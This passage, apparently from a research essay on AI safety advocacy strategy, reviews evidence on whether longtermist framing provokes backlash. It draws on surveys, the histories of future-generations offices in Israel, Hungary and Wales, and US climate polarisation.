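These participants were paid volunteers who answered immediately after hearing one side, so the effects would probably be weaker in a campaign. Appeals about people nearer in time may also work better. In the climate study, writing a letter to someone who would be 28 in 2050 raised policy support by 0.18 and was the only one of five exercises that significantly increased donations. But writing a letter takes more effort than reading an excerpt, which may explain the difference. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) had 1,654 American parents read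 either a factual climate report or an AI-generated letter from the future, which for some appeared to come from their own child. The letters increased empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations.

About a quarter of people in these researchers' American samples score as longtermists, which means they average at least 75 out of 100 on the statements for every period up to a million years. One statement is that improving the distant future is "a key moral priority", which is almost the same wording as the description that did so badly in Rethink Priorities' research. The two results are compatible, because many people can agree with that statement and still like it less than a plan to prevent pandemics.

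### Party differences

Concern for future generations divides Americans less than climate change does. In four American samples totaling 3,558 people, Syropoulos and colleagues found that conservatism correlated at −0.21 with a sense of duty to future generations and at −0.45 with a sense of duty to reduce climate change. Ideology accounts for about 4% of the variation in the first and 20% in the second. Republicans felt more responsible for future generations than for the climate, though Democrats scored highest on both. In 34 European countries, agreement with reforms for future generations was almost unrelated to ideology.

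A larger American project found support in both parties for specific policies to protect future generations. *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations* (Law, Gittle and colleagues, 2025) reports eight preregistered studies with 6,464 participants, including three weighted samples of 1,000 adults. Americans greatly underestimated how many others supported such policies, and correcting the mistake increased their own support. Attempts to increase their concern for future people had mixed results. The main surveys used 20 policies that had done well in pilot studies, so they don't show how people would react to a costly or unpopular one.

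Future generations may still be a slightly worse subject than AI for an advocate who wants to avoid association with the left. *What's scaring people about AI?* reports Travis M.'s October 2025 survey of 403 Americans, which found that political views did not predict overall concern about AI. Conservatives were a little less worried about inequality and discrimination, but not about the other 14 subjects. If both findings are right, adding future people to a warning about AI could give it a mild Democratic tilt. But a sample of 403 could easily miss a weak relationship. Rethink Priorities found that every cause it tested, including AI safety and pandemic preparedness, appealed most to Democrats and least to Republicans, whatever wording it used.

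### Believing in extinction and ranking it low

Believing that a danger is near may not be enough by itself to make voters prioritize it. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all those surveyed thought extinction was likely and did not put AI in their top two.

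Subtracting that quarter from the 27% leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two, or about one in fourteen of those who expected it. Another 4% or so of voters ranked AI in their top two without expecting extinction, or about one in eighteen of everyone else. The figures are rounded, so the true gap could be a bit larger or smaller, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made hardly any difference to whether a voter cared about AI as an issue.

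Longtermist language can't easily explain this. These voters had already accepted the frightening claim that Nanda and Alexander wanted advocates to lead with. Some may have said "likely" without much thought, and others may doubt that any politician can help. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives, after which opinion could move very quickly. He compares the issue to abortion, where polls didn't show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade** would hurt Republicans until it happened. If he is right, how much the danger matters to voters will depend more on events than on whether advocates say "longtermism" or "existential risk".

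### What opponents attack

None of these studies exposed people to opposing messages. In politics, someone who hears an argument for AI safety may soon hear that the people making it are a cult funded by billionaires, and a message that does well alone might do badly after such an attack. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk, notes that there is little research on how people respond even to the arguments for AI risk. A better test of backlash would show voters the same bill with either a near-term or a far-future justification, add an attack on its supporters, and then ask how they would vote.

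The opponents' own words are the best evidence. In 2022 MacAskill thought that critics of his book objected mostly to utilitarianism, Elon Musk's endorsement and the movement's links with billionaires, and less to longtermism itself. He also noticed that many people on Twitter hated the idea of AI risk, which they saw as a "tech bro issue" or "doomsday cultism", although AI risk was a small part of the book. He was judging his own reception and preferred to keep the word "longtermism", so he isn't a neutral witness, but later events support him.

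The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction didn't mention future people, but Andreessen called the movement a cult within weeks. His manifesto then attacked "existential risk", the phrase Alexander had recommended as safer. Andreessen shares many of the longtermists' hopes for the far future, so he is unlikely to object to thinking about it. The Pentagon later invoked effective altruism in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

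On the left, the philosophy itself is a target. When Jaan Tallinn said that climate change would not be an existential risk without a runaway scenario, Torres argued in Current Affairs that the "deeper reason" for the remark was longtermism. Longtermists' published arguments about trillions of future lives give critics like Torres more to quote, and those arguments will stay in print even if longtermists adopt a new slogan. Philosophers also still connect longtermism with AI risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that doubts about AI risk could weaken the case for longtermism, because so many longtermists call AI the leading existential risk of the century.

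Advocates can therefore stop talking about the distant future without losing much public support, and they may gain a little, but opponents are unlikely to drop the subject. Nanda can honestly answer a hostile question about longtermism by saying that he doesn't hold the view and fears for people alive today. An advocate who does hold it needs an answer that will still look honest when someone quotes their past writing.

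## Offices for future generations in Israel, Hungary, Wales and the United Nations

Israel, Hungary and Wales each created an office to represent future generations between 2001 and 2016, and the United Nations adopted a declaration on future generations in 2024. A government that appoints someone to speak for future people may lose a new road or miss a budget deadline, whereas survey participants lose nothing by agreeing that those people matter. All four openly stated a duty to future people, so if that aim provokes opposition by itself, there should be evidence of it in their histories.

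These offices test a mild form of the longtermist aim. Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) opens with a letter from "Ameerah", an imaginary ten-year-old living in Wales in 2050. She would be born around 2040, when most of the taxpayers who now fund the office will still be alive. Strong longtermists care mainly about people thousands of years in the future, and none of the disputes over these offices was about people that distant.

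### Israel's power to hold up a bill

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, set up its Commission for Future Generations in 2001. A special parliamentary committee chose the commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, a judge who had been legal adviser to the Knesset's constitution and law committee. His remit included the environment, natural resources, science, the national economy and the budget. According to the World Future Council (2016), a foundation that promotes such offices, the commission could also initiate bills.

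The commission's most important power was to request time to comment on a bill before Knesset members voted on it. This could give it leverage over the finance minister, because Israeli law dissolves the Knesset if members haven't passed a budget by the end of March. If the commission asked in mid-March for four weeks to study a budget bill, the minister would have to remove whatever the commission disliked or risk an election, unless members refused the request. A sensible minister would consult the commission beforehand, so it might not need to ask. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations (2001-2006) (NCFG)*, an entry in a directory of sustainable development councils, reports the World Future Council's view that the commission had an informal veto over law-making.

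The commission closed in 2006, after five years, and the Knesset did not renew it. The researcher Teschner, cited by FDSD, a charity concerned with democracy and sustainable development, blamed the commission's cost and Knesset members' feeling that it had "too much authority to interfere in their work". One member complained that it had gone beyond supplying facts and was "determining morally what is good and what is bad". These complaints were about the commission's general role rather than a particular bill.

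The member's complaint concerns the idea of the office as well as its power. Anyone who speaks for future people has to make moral judgements, because facts alone can't settle how many jobs today are worth a cleaner aquifer in 2060. Legislators regularly hear moral judgements from lobbyists, clergy and each other, and rarely try to remove the people who make them, but Shoham's were harder to ignore because he could delay their work.

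### Hungary's ombudsman

Hungary's parliament created an ombudsman for future generations in 2007. An ombudsman is an official who investigates complaints about public authorities. Védegylet (Protect the Future), a campaign group, had lobbied for the post for years with strong support from the country's president, László Sólyom. Parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, in May 2008. By that December he had an office of about 40 people, according to CONVERGE, a research project on sustainability.

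Fülöp's job included enforcing environmental law, as he told Johnson and Asquith in an interview halfway through his six-year term. The 2010 article *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact* describes his powers as "strong and very specific". He was also independent, with the same standing as the ombudsmen for civil rights, minorities and privacy.

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won the 2010 election with enough seats to write a new constitution, which took effect in January 2012. It replaced the separate ombudsmen with a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, and Fülöp became one of the commissioner's deputies. Kiss (2012), in *The End of a New Hope*, wrote that this "significantly downgraded" the position. Kiss was hardly neutral, writing for an environmental network that Fülöp had helped to found. But in *The Role of the Ombudsman*, the Office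 of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights itself gives the institutional changes as the reason Fülöp resigned. He left on 1 September 2012, more than a year and a half before his term was due to end.

The reform looks more like an attempt to reduce the number of independent critics than a right-wing government's revenge on a green watchdog. Sólyom, the office's most powerful supporter, had become president in 2005 with Fidesz's votes, so the office did not belong to the left. The reform also affected ombudsmen who had nothing to do with future generations. The minorities ombudsman also became a deputy, according to the Library of the Hungarian Parliament. The government abolished the privacy ombudsman's office and ended the ombudsman's term early, and the European Commission began legal proceedings against Hungary over it.

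Hungary's parliament has since been fairly supportive of the weaker post. In February 2017 it elected another environmental lawyer, Gyula Bándi, as deputy for future generations by 178 votes to 5, according to Daily News Hungary's *Environmental lawyer Bandi elected as green ombudsman*. The governing parties then held just under two-thirds of the 199 seats, so at least 45 of those votes came from outside them. Few members of any party seem to have objected to the office's aim once the office had lost its independence.

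### Wales and the M4 relief road

Wales copied parts of the Hungarian model. Debisso and Szabó (2021) consider the two offices much more like each other than like Norway's ombudsman for children. But the Welsh commissioner has less power than its Hungarian counterpart. The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies, including the Welsh Government, to set objectives that serve seven goals for Wales's economy, society, environment and culture. The commissioner advises these bodies, carries out research and monitors their progress.

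In *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, a briefing for the Welsh parliament (the Senedd), Minnis (2026) identifies the "section 20 review" as the commissioner's strongest power. The commissioner can investigate how well a public body is protecting future generations and recommend changes. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless it has a good reason not to. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, couldn't stop a project or delay a vote, and she completed only two such reviews in her seven years, one on public purchasing and one on the Welsh Government.

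Howe still made enemies, and her office's first serious opponent was Labour, the party that had created it. The Labour-led Welsh Government wanted to build a 14-mile motorway south of Newport to relieve the crowded M4. The route crossed the Gwent Levels, a protected wetland. The BBC's *M4 plan could set dangerous precedent, says commissioner* reports that, while a public inquiry was considering the £1.1 billion plan, Howe said ministers were misinterpreting their own Act and might set a "dangerous precedent". In its closing submission to the inquiry, the government called her suggestions "wholly unwarranted" (Clark, 2018, *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism*).

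Both sides could claim to be following the Act, because it requires public bodies to maximise their contribution to every goal. A motorway may raise incomes in Newport but destroy part of a wetland, and the goals include no rule for weighing prosperity against wildlife. Ministers could reasonably answer that elected politicians should decide, which is similar to the Knesset member's complaint.

In June 2019 Mark Drakeford, who had become first minister six months earlier, cancelled the road as Howe had wanted, even though the inquiry's inspector had backed it. Fisher, a journalist writing for an accountancy magazine, calls Howe's intervention "a major factor". Drakeford's decision letter suggests she had less influence. CIHT's *Newport relief road scrapped by Welsh Government* quotes the letter, in which he wrote that the cabinet had already refused in April to fund the project, whose cost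 had reached £1.4 billion. He added that he gave more weight to environmental damage than the inspector had. That was close to Howe's argument, but a new leader with a tight budget might have reached the same decision without her.

Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019) records that the business group CBI Wales called the M4 decision a "dark day for the Welsh economy", while Howe praised it as "brave". Howe and the government still disagreed about what the Act required, and she arranged a meeting to discuss it, according to Clark's *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* (2019).

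### The 2026 Senedd election

Before the May 2026 election, the Welsh Conservatives promised to abolish the commissioner's post and office. Their manifesto, *Fix Wales* (2026), lists the promise under the heading "Cut waste", next to closing Wales's overseas offices and ending spending on solar-powered canoes in Peru. It also includes a promise to build the M4 relief road. The manifesto contains no argument against caring about future people, and according to its foreword, cancelled projects such as the road have harmed "the prospects of the next generation". Supporters of the road also think it would help Wales's children, who will need jobs.

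Jones (2026) reports in *Climate experts say Reform UK manifesto threatens Wales’ clean energy progress* that Reform UK, a party further to the right, would scrap Wales's net-zero targets and review its environmental laws. Climate is one of the commissioner's main concerns, so he would have had a difficult time under a Reform government, whatever its view of his office.

Neither party took power. Plaid Cymru, which wants Welsh independence, formed a government, but plans for the M4 road returned anyway. On the morning of 6 October, Derek Walker, Howe's successor, cited the summer's extreme heat and wildfires and urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" (Price (2026), *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). That afternoon the government announced an 18-month study of road improvements around Newport, according to Nation.Cymru's *Third Menai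 crossing plans revived as ministers announce study into M4 road* (2026).

Labour, now in opposition, wanted more than a study. Its Welsh leader, Ken Skates, told the BBC there was "no other option on the table" than a relief road (quoted in Ames (2026), *Newport M4 congestion*). On 21 October the party put down a motion in the Senedd that called the government's plans "inadequate" (Groves (2026), *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road after axing plans*). Labour had supported the road in 2018, cancelled it in 2019 and asked for it again in 2026. Its support for the office it created evidently did not predict whether it would follow the office's advice.

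The commissioner is still at work, with a section 20 review for 2026 called Project Ynni (*ynni* is Welsh for energy). The demand in Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* could annoy a new set of businesses, but the Conservatives say in their manifesto that they want Wales to get the most out of its "AI and Semiconductor Growth Zones".

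### Lord Bird's bill

Lord Bird, an independent member of the House of Lords who founded the street magazine *The Big Issue*, has tried to extend the Welsh approach to the whole United Kingdom. His bill would have created a UK commission for future generations and a joint parliamentary committee, and made one minister in each department responsible for the subject. It would also have required the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's economic forecasts, to consider future generations.

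The Lords passed the bill in February 2022. Lord Watson, speaking for Labour, said that 36 peers had spoken in the main debate and, "with very few exceptions", had warmly welcomed the bill's aim (Hansard (2022)). Watson supported the bill, so he had a reason to be generous about its reception, but its sponsorship also crossed party lines. Bird's partner in the House of Commons was Simon Fell, a Conservative MP (UK Parliament (2022)).

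The bill never became law. The government controls most of the Commons timetable, and a backbench peer's bill usually fails unless ministers give it time. Ministers never adopted this one, and by July Bird had introduced a new version in the Lords. A British government that dislikes a private bill can let it run out of time without winning a vote or arguing that future people don't matter, whereas opponents of longtermism in the United States have had to campaign in public.

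### The United Nations declaration

At a summit on 22 September 2024, the UN's member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as one of two annexes to the Pact for the Future, a list of 56 promised actions on subjects from disarmament to development finance. The negotiations took about nine months and went badly towards the end. Diplomats often use a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects by a deadline. Governments objected several times before the summit, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024).

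Russia objected until the last morning. With support from Iran, North Korea, Syria and a few other allies, it proposed an amendment stressing that the UN should not interfere in countries' internal affairs. The amendment also put negotiations between governments first, which UN (2024) describes as playing down the role of civil society and business. The General Assembly voted not to consider the amendment, then adopted the whole package by consensus.

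UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, says Russia had objected to 25 parts of the draft, on subjects including disarmament, national jurisdiction, reproductive health and gender. It doesn't list future generations, though a Ukrainian outlet would have had strong reason to report Russian opposition on that subject.

The consensus means only that no government insisted on a vote against the final text. The declaration is also non-binding, as Kyiv Post points out, so a government could accept it and then approve a coal mine. Even so, 193 governments that agree on very little let a statement of duty to future people go through, and those that fought the package did so over sovereignty.

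### What the opposition followed

Bird's bill never created anything for a later government to keep or abolish. The table compares the other four cases.

| | Powers | Origin | Costs opponents could see | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 2001 | Strong: could initiate bills and seek delays | The Knesset, through its own committee | Running costs and slower legislation | Closed in 2006 |
| Hungary, 2008 | Strong: independent ombudsman | Campaigners and a president elected with opposition votes | About 40 staff | Became a deputy's post in 2012 |
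| Wales, 2016 | Mostly advisory | A Labour-led government | Running costs and the cancelled road | Survives, though the Conservatives want to abolish it |
| United Nations, 2024 | None | Consensus of governments | Almost none | Still stands |

If the idea of representing future people were enough to provoke a backlash, the declaration and the Hungarian deputy's post would probably have caused more trouble. Politicians may be hiding their opinions, since few would admit to not caring about unborn children, and calling an office wasteful is a convenient way to oppose it if they dislike its purpose. But if nobody dares to attack the aim in public, stating it openly seems unlikely to lose an office much support.

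Party competition explains some of the backlash against these offices, but it doesn't easily explain why their creators so often turned on them. Labour's opponents promised to abolish the Welsh office, and the Hungarian ombudsman lost his independence after a change of government. But Labour ministers attacked Howe years before the Conservatives' 2026 manifesto, Fidesz had helped to elect the Hungarian office's chief patron, and members of the Knesset closed a body that the Knesset had set up.

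The power to obstruct best explains the backlash. Each of the two strong offices was abolished or lost its independence, while the two arrangements with little or no power survived. The complaints also fit this explanation, since Knesset members objected to interference in their work and Welsh ministers objected when Howe challenged a project they wanted. The M4 dispute shows that an office can make enemies without a legal veto if people can connect it with something they've lost. This is bad news for AI safety advocates who hope that changing their vocabulary will protect them. A regulator who can delay the release of an AI model has a power much like the one Knesset members resented, and would have it over some of the richest companies in the world.

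Four cases are too few to establish any of this firmly. If two of the four had failed by chance, there would be a one-in-six chance that they were the two strong ones. Comparing several explanations makes it more likely that one will fit by luck. It's also debatable whether a declaration with no staff or budget can "survive" in the same sense as an office. The reform that ended Hungary's ombudsman also affected other watchdogs, so his environmental powers may not have been a reason for it.

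Labour led every Welsh government from 1999 until May 2026, so the Welsh office had not faced a change of governing party before then. The Hungarian office faced one after two years and did not survive it. If a Conservative government had taken over in Cardiff in 2018, the Welsh office might have closed, as the Israeli and Hungarian ones did.

A better test would include many more watchdogs, such as New Zealand's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, which Debisso and Szabó also class with the Hungarian model. It would also need some unrelated to future generations, like Hungary's privacy ombudsman. If governments close powerful watchdogs of every kind at about the same rate, the mention of future people probably makes little difference to whether an office survives.

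## How climate change became a partisan issue in the United States

Climate policy is a closer parallel to AI safety than the offices for future generations are, because it threatened some of the world's largest companies. The offices cost little and threatened few businesses. In 1998 Republicans were about as likely as Democrats to say that global warming had already begun. By 2026 Democrats were more likely to say so by 54 percentage points, and Congress, which had once passed environmental laws almost unanimously, was passing and repealing climate laws with one party's votes.

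### From unanimous votes to party-line votes

In 1970 the Senate passed the Clean Air Act by 73 votes to 0 and the House by 374 to 1, according to the Natural Resources Council of Maine's *Climate Action Needs Bipartisan Spirit*. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 355 to 4, according to Legal Planet's *Environmental Law in a Time of Innocence* (2023). This consensus held even when President Nixon, a Republican who supported environmental protection, vetoed a $24 billion clean water bill as too costly. Majorities from both parties overrode him, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center.

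Climate change reached national politics in the hot, dry summer of 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress he was 99% certain that the warming was real. Some climate scientists thought he was overstating the evidence, but the issue did not divide the parties. The Reagan administration helped create the UN panel that reviews climate science. George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In 1992 the Senate approved the UN's framework convention on climate change, which set no binding limits, without recording individual votes. Jeffrey Heninger describes this period in *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, part of which appears as AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*.

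Binding measures had much less support in Congress. In 1993 President Clinton proposed an energy tax based on British thermal units (BTUs), but Congress replaced it with a small increase in the petrol tax. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed any treaty that limited emissions in rich countries but not in developing ones. Clinton's negotiators agreed to such a treaty in Kyoto that December, but Clinton never asked the Senate to ratify it.

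The next bills would have capped emissions and let companies trade permits, a system known as cap and trade. In 2003 the Senate rejected a bill from the Republican John McCain and the Democrat Joe Lieberman by 55 votes to 43, though six Republicans voted for it. In June 2009 the House passed the larger Waxman-Markey bill by 219 to 212, with only eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. The Senate never voted on that bill.

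A year later Bob Inglis, a conservative Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his party's primary runoff with 29% of the vote. Inglis had opposed Waxman-Markey, but he accepted climate science and had proposed a carbon tax that would pay for cuts in payroll taxes. He had also angered many of the same voters by voting for the 2008 bank bailout, so climate was not the only reason he lost, but other Republicans could still see the risk of agreeing with him about it.

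Congress passed a major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in 2022 without a single Republican vote. In 2025, Republicans passed a law, with no Democratic support, that ended many of its clean energy tax credits early. President Trump withdrew from the Paris climate agreement on his first day back in office and announced in January 2026 that the United States would also leave the 1992 UN climate convention. In February, the Environmental Protection Agency revoked its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for most federal limits on them. In March, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more about climate change, according to a Pew poll reported in Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

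### Politicians divided before voters

The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores each member of Congress from 0 to 100 on how often they vote as it recommends. The table compares the parties' average House scores with the percentages of Democrats and Republicans who told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. The House scores come from Dykstra's *Keeping score on the environment*. The poll figures come from Guber's *A Cooling Climate for Change* (2013) for 1998, McCright and Dunlap's *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (2011) for 2001 to 2010, and Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* for 2026.

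| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| House voting score, 1980 | 54 | 37 | 17 |
| House voting score, 2000 | 77 | 17 | 60 |
| House voting score, 2019 | 95 | 13 | 82 |
| Warming has begun, 1998 | 46 | 47 | −1 |
| Warming has begun, 2001 | 60 | 49 | 11 |
| Warming has begun, 2007 | 70 | 46 | 24 |
| Warming has begun, 2010 | 70 | 29 | 41 |
| Warming has begun, 2026 | 82 | 28 | 54 |

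By 2000 the parties in the House were 60 points apart, while ordinary Democrats and Republicans still mostly agreed about whether warming had begun. So Republican politicians can't have been copying their voters on that question. More likely, voters later copied the politicians, as research on elite cues would predict.

The two measures aren't fully comparable, because the League's scores cover every environmental issue and the group chooses which votes to count. If it picks votes that divide the parties, the scores exaggerate the split. Voters may also have disagreed about environmental spending before they disagreed about the facts.

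McCright and Dunlap have further evidence that people learned their party's position. Across the ten polls from 2001 to 2010, 79% of Democrats with a college degree said warming had begun, compared with 59% of those without one. Among Republicans the figures were 45% and 40%. Republicans who said they understood global warming very well were less likely to think it had begun (37%) than other Republicans (44%). If ignorance were the main cause of Republican doubt, education should have reduced it far more. But people rated their own understanding, and those who follow politics closely may just feel better informed.

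### Industry-funded doubt

McCright and Dunlap blame much of the division on an organised campaign by fossil fuel companies, conservative foundations and think tanks. Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 and spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political donations. Conservative think tanks published work by the few scientists who rejected the mainstream view. Journalists who felt obliged to present both sides then gave those scientists far more attention than their evidence deserved.

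The timing of the conservative think tanks' campaign fits the split among voters fairly well. Heninger dates the first sceptical publication by a major conservative think tank to 1991, and such publications became common in 1996 and 1997, shortly before voters began to divide. The campaign also disputed what voters later divided over, whether warming was happening and people were causing it.

The coalition disbanded in 2001, and by about 2004 most big newspapers had stopped treating the basic science as an open debate, but the partisan gap among voters grew faster after that. ExxonMobil and others continued to fund sceptics for some years. Perhaps the campaign no longer needed much money once Republican leaders were repeating its claims.

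Donations are also poor evidence that companies bought the party's position. Karol (2018), in *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues*, reports that oil and gas companies gave 62% of their contributions to Republicans in 1990, and coal companies 59%. Both shares rose sharply afterwards. The parties' voting records had been moving apart since the 1970s, so the industry may have been rewarding politicians who already agreed with it. Industry probably supplied Republicans with arguments and made it harder for them to change their minds, but it didn't create their preference for less regulation.

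### Al Gore

Al Gore held congressional hearings on climate change in the 1980s, became Clinton's vice president and flew to Kyoto to rescue the treaty negotiations. His documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in May 2006. Guber suspects that Gore helped politicise the issue by making it famous, because Republicans who disliked him had a new reason to doubt the science.

Al Gore's voting record did not make him an obvious villain at first. In 1980 he scored 35 on the League of Conservation Voters' scale, while Newt Gingrich, who later led the Republicans to a House majority, scored 50. Gore's early hearings didn't divide the public either.

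Nearly half of the growth in the partisan gap between 2001 and 2010 came before *An Inconvenient Truth* was released in May 2006. In McCright and Dunlap's yearly figures, which come from Gallup's March environment poll, the gap grew from 11 points in 2001 to 25 in 2006. It was 24 points in 2007, then rose to 33 in 2008, after Gore won the Nobel Peace Prize, and 41 in 2010.

The sharpest fall in Republican belief, from 42% to 32%, came between March 2008 and March 2009, when Barack Obama won the presidency and the economy collapsed. Each party's figure comes from roughly 400 people a year, so small annual changes could be chance, but this one is probably too large. A new Democratic president who promised climate legislation explains the timing better than a film that was nearly three years old.

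Gore also tried to recruit Republicans. In 2008 his campaign paid for a television advertisement in which Gingrich sat on a sofa with the Democratic Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, and agreed that the country had to act on climate change. Gingrich disowned the advertisement when he ran for president in 2011. Republican messengers might have slowed the division, but only if their party didn't punish them for speaking.

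### Remedies that enlarged government

Republicans may have rejected climate science partly because most proposed remedies gave government more power, which would be a case of solution aversion. The BTU tax was easy to attack because it covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, which produce almost no carbon dioxide, and because Clinton weakened it with exemptions for favoured industries. Democrats who had voted for it suffered in the 1994 elections, although a ban on assault weapons, which the National Rifle Association had organised against, was also an issue.

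Republicans also opposed climate remedies that used markets, which suggests that the size of government wasn't their main objection. They had accepted such a remedy before. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which President Bush signed, set up a market in permits to reduce acid rain and passed the Senate by 89 votes to 10 and the House by 401 to 25. Waxman-Markey used the same basic method for carbon dioxide, but only eight House Republicans voted for it. Inglis's proposed carbon tax would have left total federal revenue unchanged, and he still lost his primary.

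The cost of cutting emissions explains the partisan divide better than the type of policy proposed. Acid rain came mainly from coal-fired power plants, which could buy cleaner coal or fit equipment to their chimneys. Carbon dioxide came from nearly every car, furnace and factory in the country. A carbon market would have raised energy prices, and opponents called it "cap and tax".

### Environmentalists' alliance with Democrats

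Heninger thinks the split was avoidable. In his account, environmentalists allied themselves with Gore and other congressional Democrats in the 1980s and didn't look seriously for a comparable Republican. He thinks they still had a chance to prevent the split in the early 1990s, because most conservative think tanks took no public position on climate until about 1996. He also blames fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks.

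Karol's history makes the alliance look older and less voluntary. The League of Conservation Voters endorsed Jimmy Carter in 1980 because it feared Ronald Reagan, and the Sierra Club, a large environmental organisation, joined it in backing Walter Mondale in 1984. Yet the gap between Democratic and Republican voters on environmental spending narrowed during the 1980s, according to AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, so endorsing Democrats evidently didn't drive Republican voters away at the time.

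*A Review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan* attacks the central claim more directly, finding little evidence that environmentalists could have won over congressional Republicans. It also criticizes Heninger for reaching his conclusion largely by eliminating other explanations. It suggests that conflict became inevitable once proposed laws threatened the profits of fossil fuel companies, which were powerful enough to find a party to represent them.

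McCain's career supports the reviewer's argument. He was the kind of Republican champion environmentalists were said to need, and he won the party's presidential nomination in 2008 while promising cap and trade. He then opposed Waxman-Markey and faced a conservative challenger in his 2010 primary. More Republican allies might have helped in 1992, when supporting climate action carried less political risk, but we can't know.

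### Parties that were dividing anyway

American parties moved apart on most issues after the 1970s. White Southerners became Republicans, which moved many oil-producing and farming districts to the party. Republican members of Congress became more likely than Democrats to represent people whose jobs depended on fossil fuels. Karol calculates that energy and mining workers made up 0.40% of the population in Democratic members' constituencies and 0.27% in Republican ones in 1971–72, compared with 0.24% and 0.74% in 2015–16.

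Geography can't explain most of the change, though. Karol also compared senators from different parties who represented the same state. Their environmental voting scores diverged about as much as those of the Senate as a whole, even though their states had the same coal mines and coastline. The senators answered to different donors, activists and primary voters.

Guber found that the parties also moved apart on other environmental problems. She combined people's worry about six problems, including water pollution and rainforest loss, into a score from 0 to 18. In 1990 a liberal Democrat was likely to score about 1 point higher than a conservative Republican with similar education and income. The difference was 2.1 points in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010. Climate advocates' mistakes can hardly explain a growing disagreement about toxic waste, unless the dispute over climate spread to other environmental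 problems.

In 2010 Americans were more divided over global warming than over any other issue in Guber's comparison, including health care and immigration. General partisan sorting explains why Republicans became the more sceptical party and why the gap kept growing, but not why climate was such an extreme case. The most likely additional causes are the high cost of cutting emissions and the wealth of the companies that opposed it. It is hard to separate the causes further because the industry coalition, Gore's vice presidency, the energy tax and Gingrich's Republican majority all arrived between 1989 and 1995.

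### Lasting beliefs and temporary fights

*Up and Down With… Polarisation* (Leifeld and Fisher, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of polarisation. It is *intrinsic* when people's beliefs move apart and become part of their identity. It is *instrumental* when politicians play up a disagreement for their own gain, then drop the subject. Intrinsic polarisation should last or get steadily worse, while instrumental polarisation should rise and fall.

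Researchers coded 1,150 congressional testimonies, noting whether each speaker accepted or rejected nine beliefs about climate science, economics and policy. They then mapped which organisations agreed in overlapping 50-week periods, and measured how closely each map resembled two equal, opposed camps.

Polarisation peaked between May and September 2015, around the release of Obama's Clean Power Plan, which required power companies to cut emissions. A smaller peak came in February 2015, when Congress approved the Keystone XL oil pipeline. By the summer of 2016 polarisation was low again, despite the presidential campaign. Reports from the UN's climate panel, a deadly typhoon in the Philippines and a severe cold spell in the United States all came when polarisation was low. Leifeld and Fisher conclude that politicians fight over events for which they can blame an opponent.

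This is good evidence about debates in Congress, but it covers only a few years, and the measure rises when more people take part as well as when they disagree more. Leifeld and Fisher also matched events to peaks by eye. They classed earlier UN climate conferences as outside events but classed the 2015 Paris conference, which fell in a polarised period, as a domestic event because Obama had helped to lead it.

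These findings are compatible with Gallup's. Voters' beliefs can diverge for decades while politicians argue loudly about climate change in some years and barely mention it in others. Advocates therefore can't infer from a quiet year in Congress that voters' views are converging.

### The ozone treaty and Britain

Republicans accepted international environmental regulation when it cost less. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Some members of the Reagan administration had resisted, and the interior secretary reportedly suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead. But Reagan called the treaty a "monumental achievement", and the Senate ratified it unanimously in 1988.

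Like climate policy, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals restricted business, and governments negotiated it while scientists were still investigating the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. But a few companies made most CFCs. The largest, DuPont, earned only a small part of its revenue from them and expected to sell substitutes, so it came to support international limits. By contrast, fossil fuels supplied more than four-fifths of American energy, and oil companies had no comparable replacement to sell. People could also picture skin cancer, a risk of ozone loss, more easily than a warmer average temperature.

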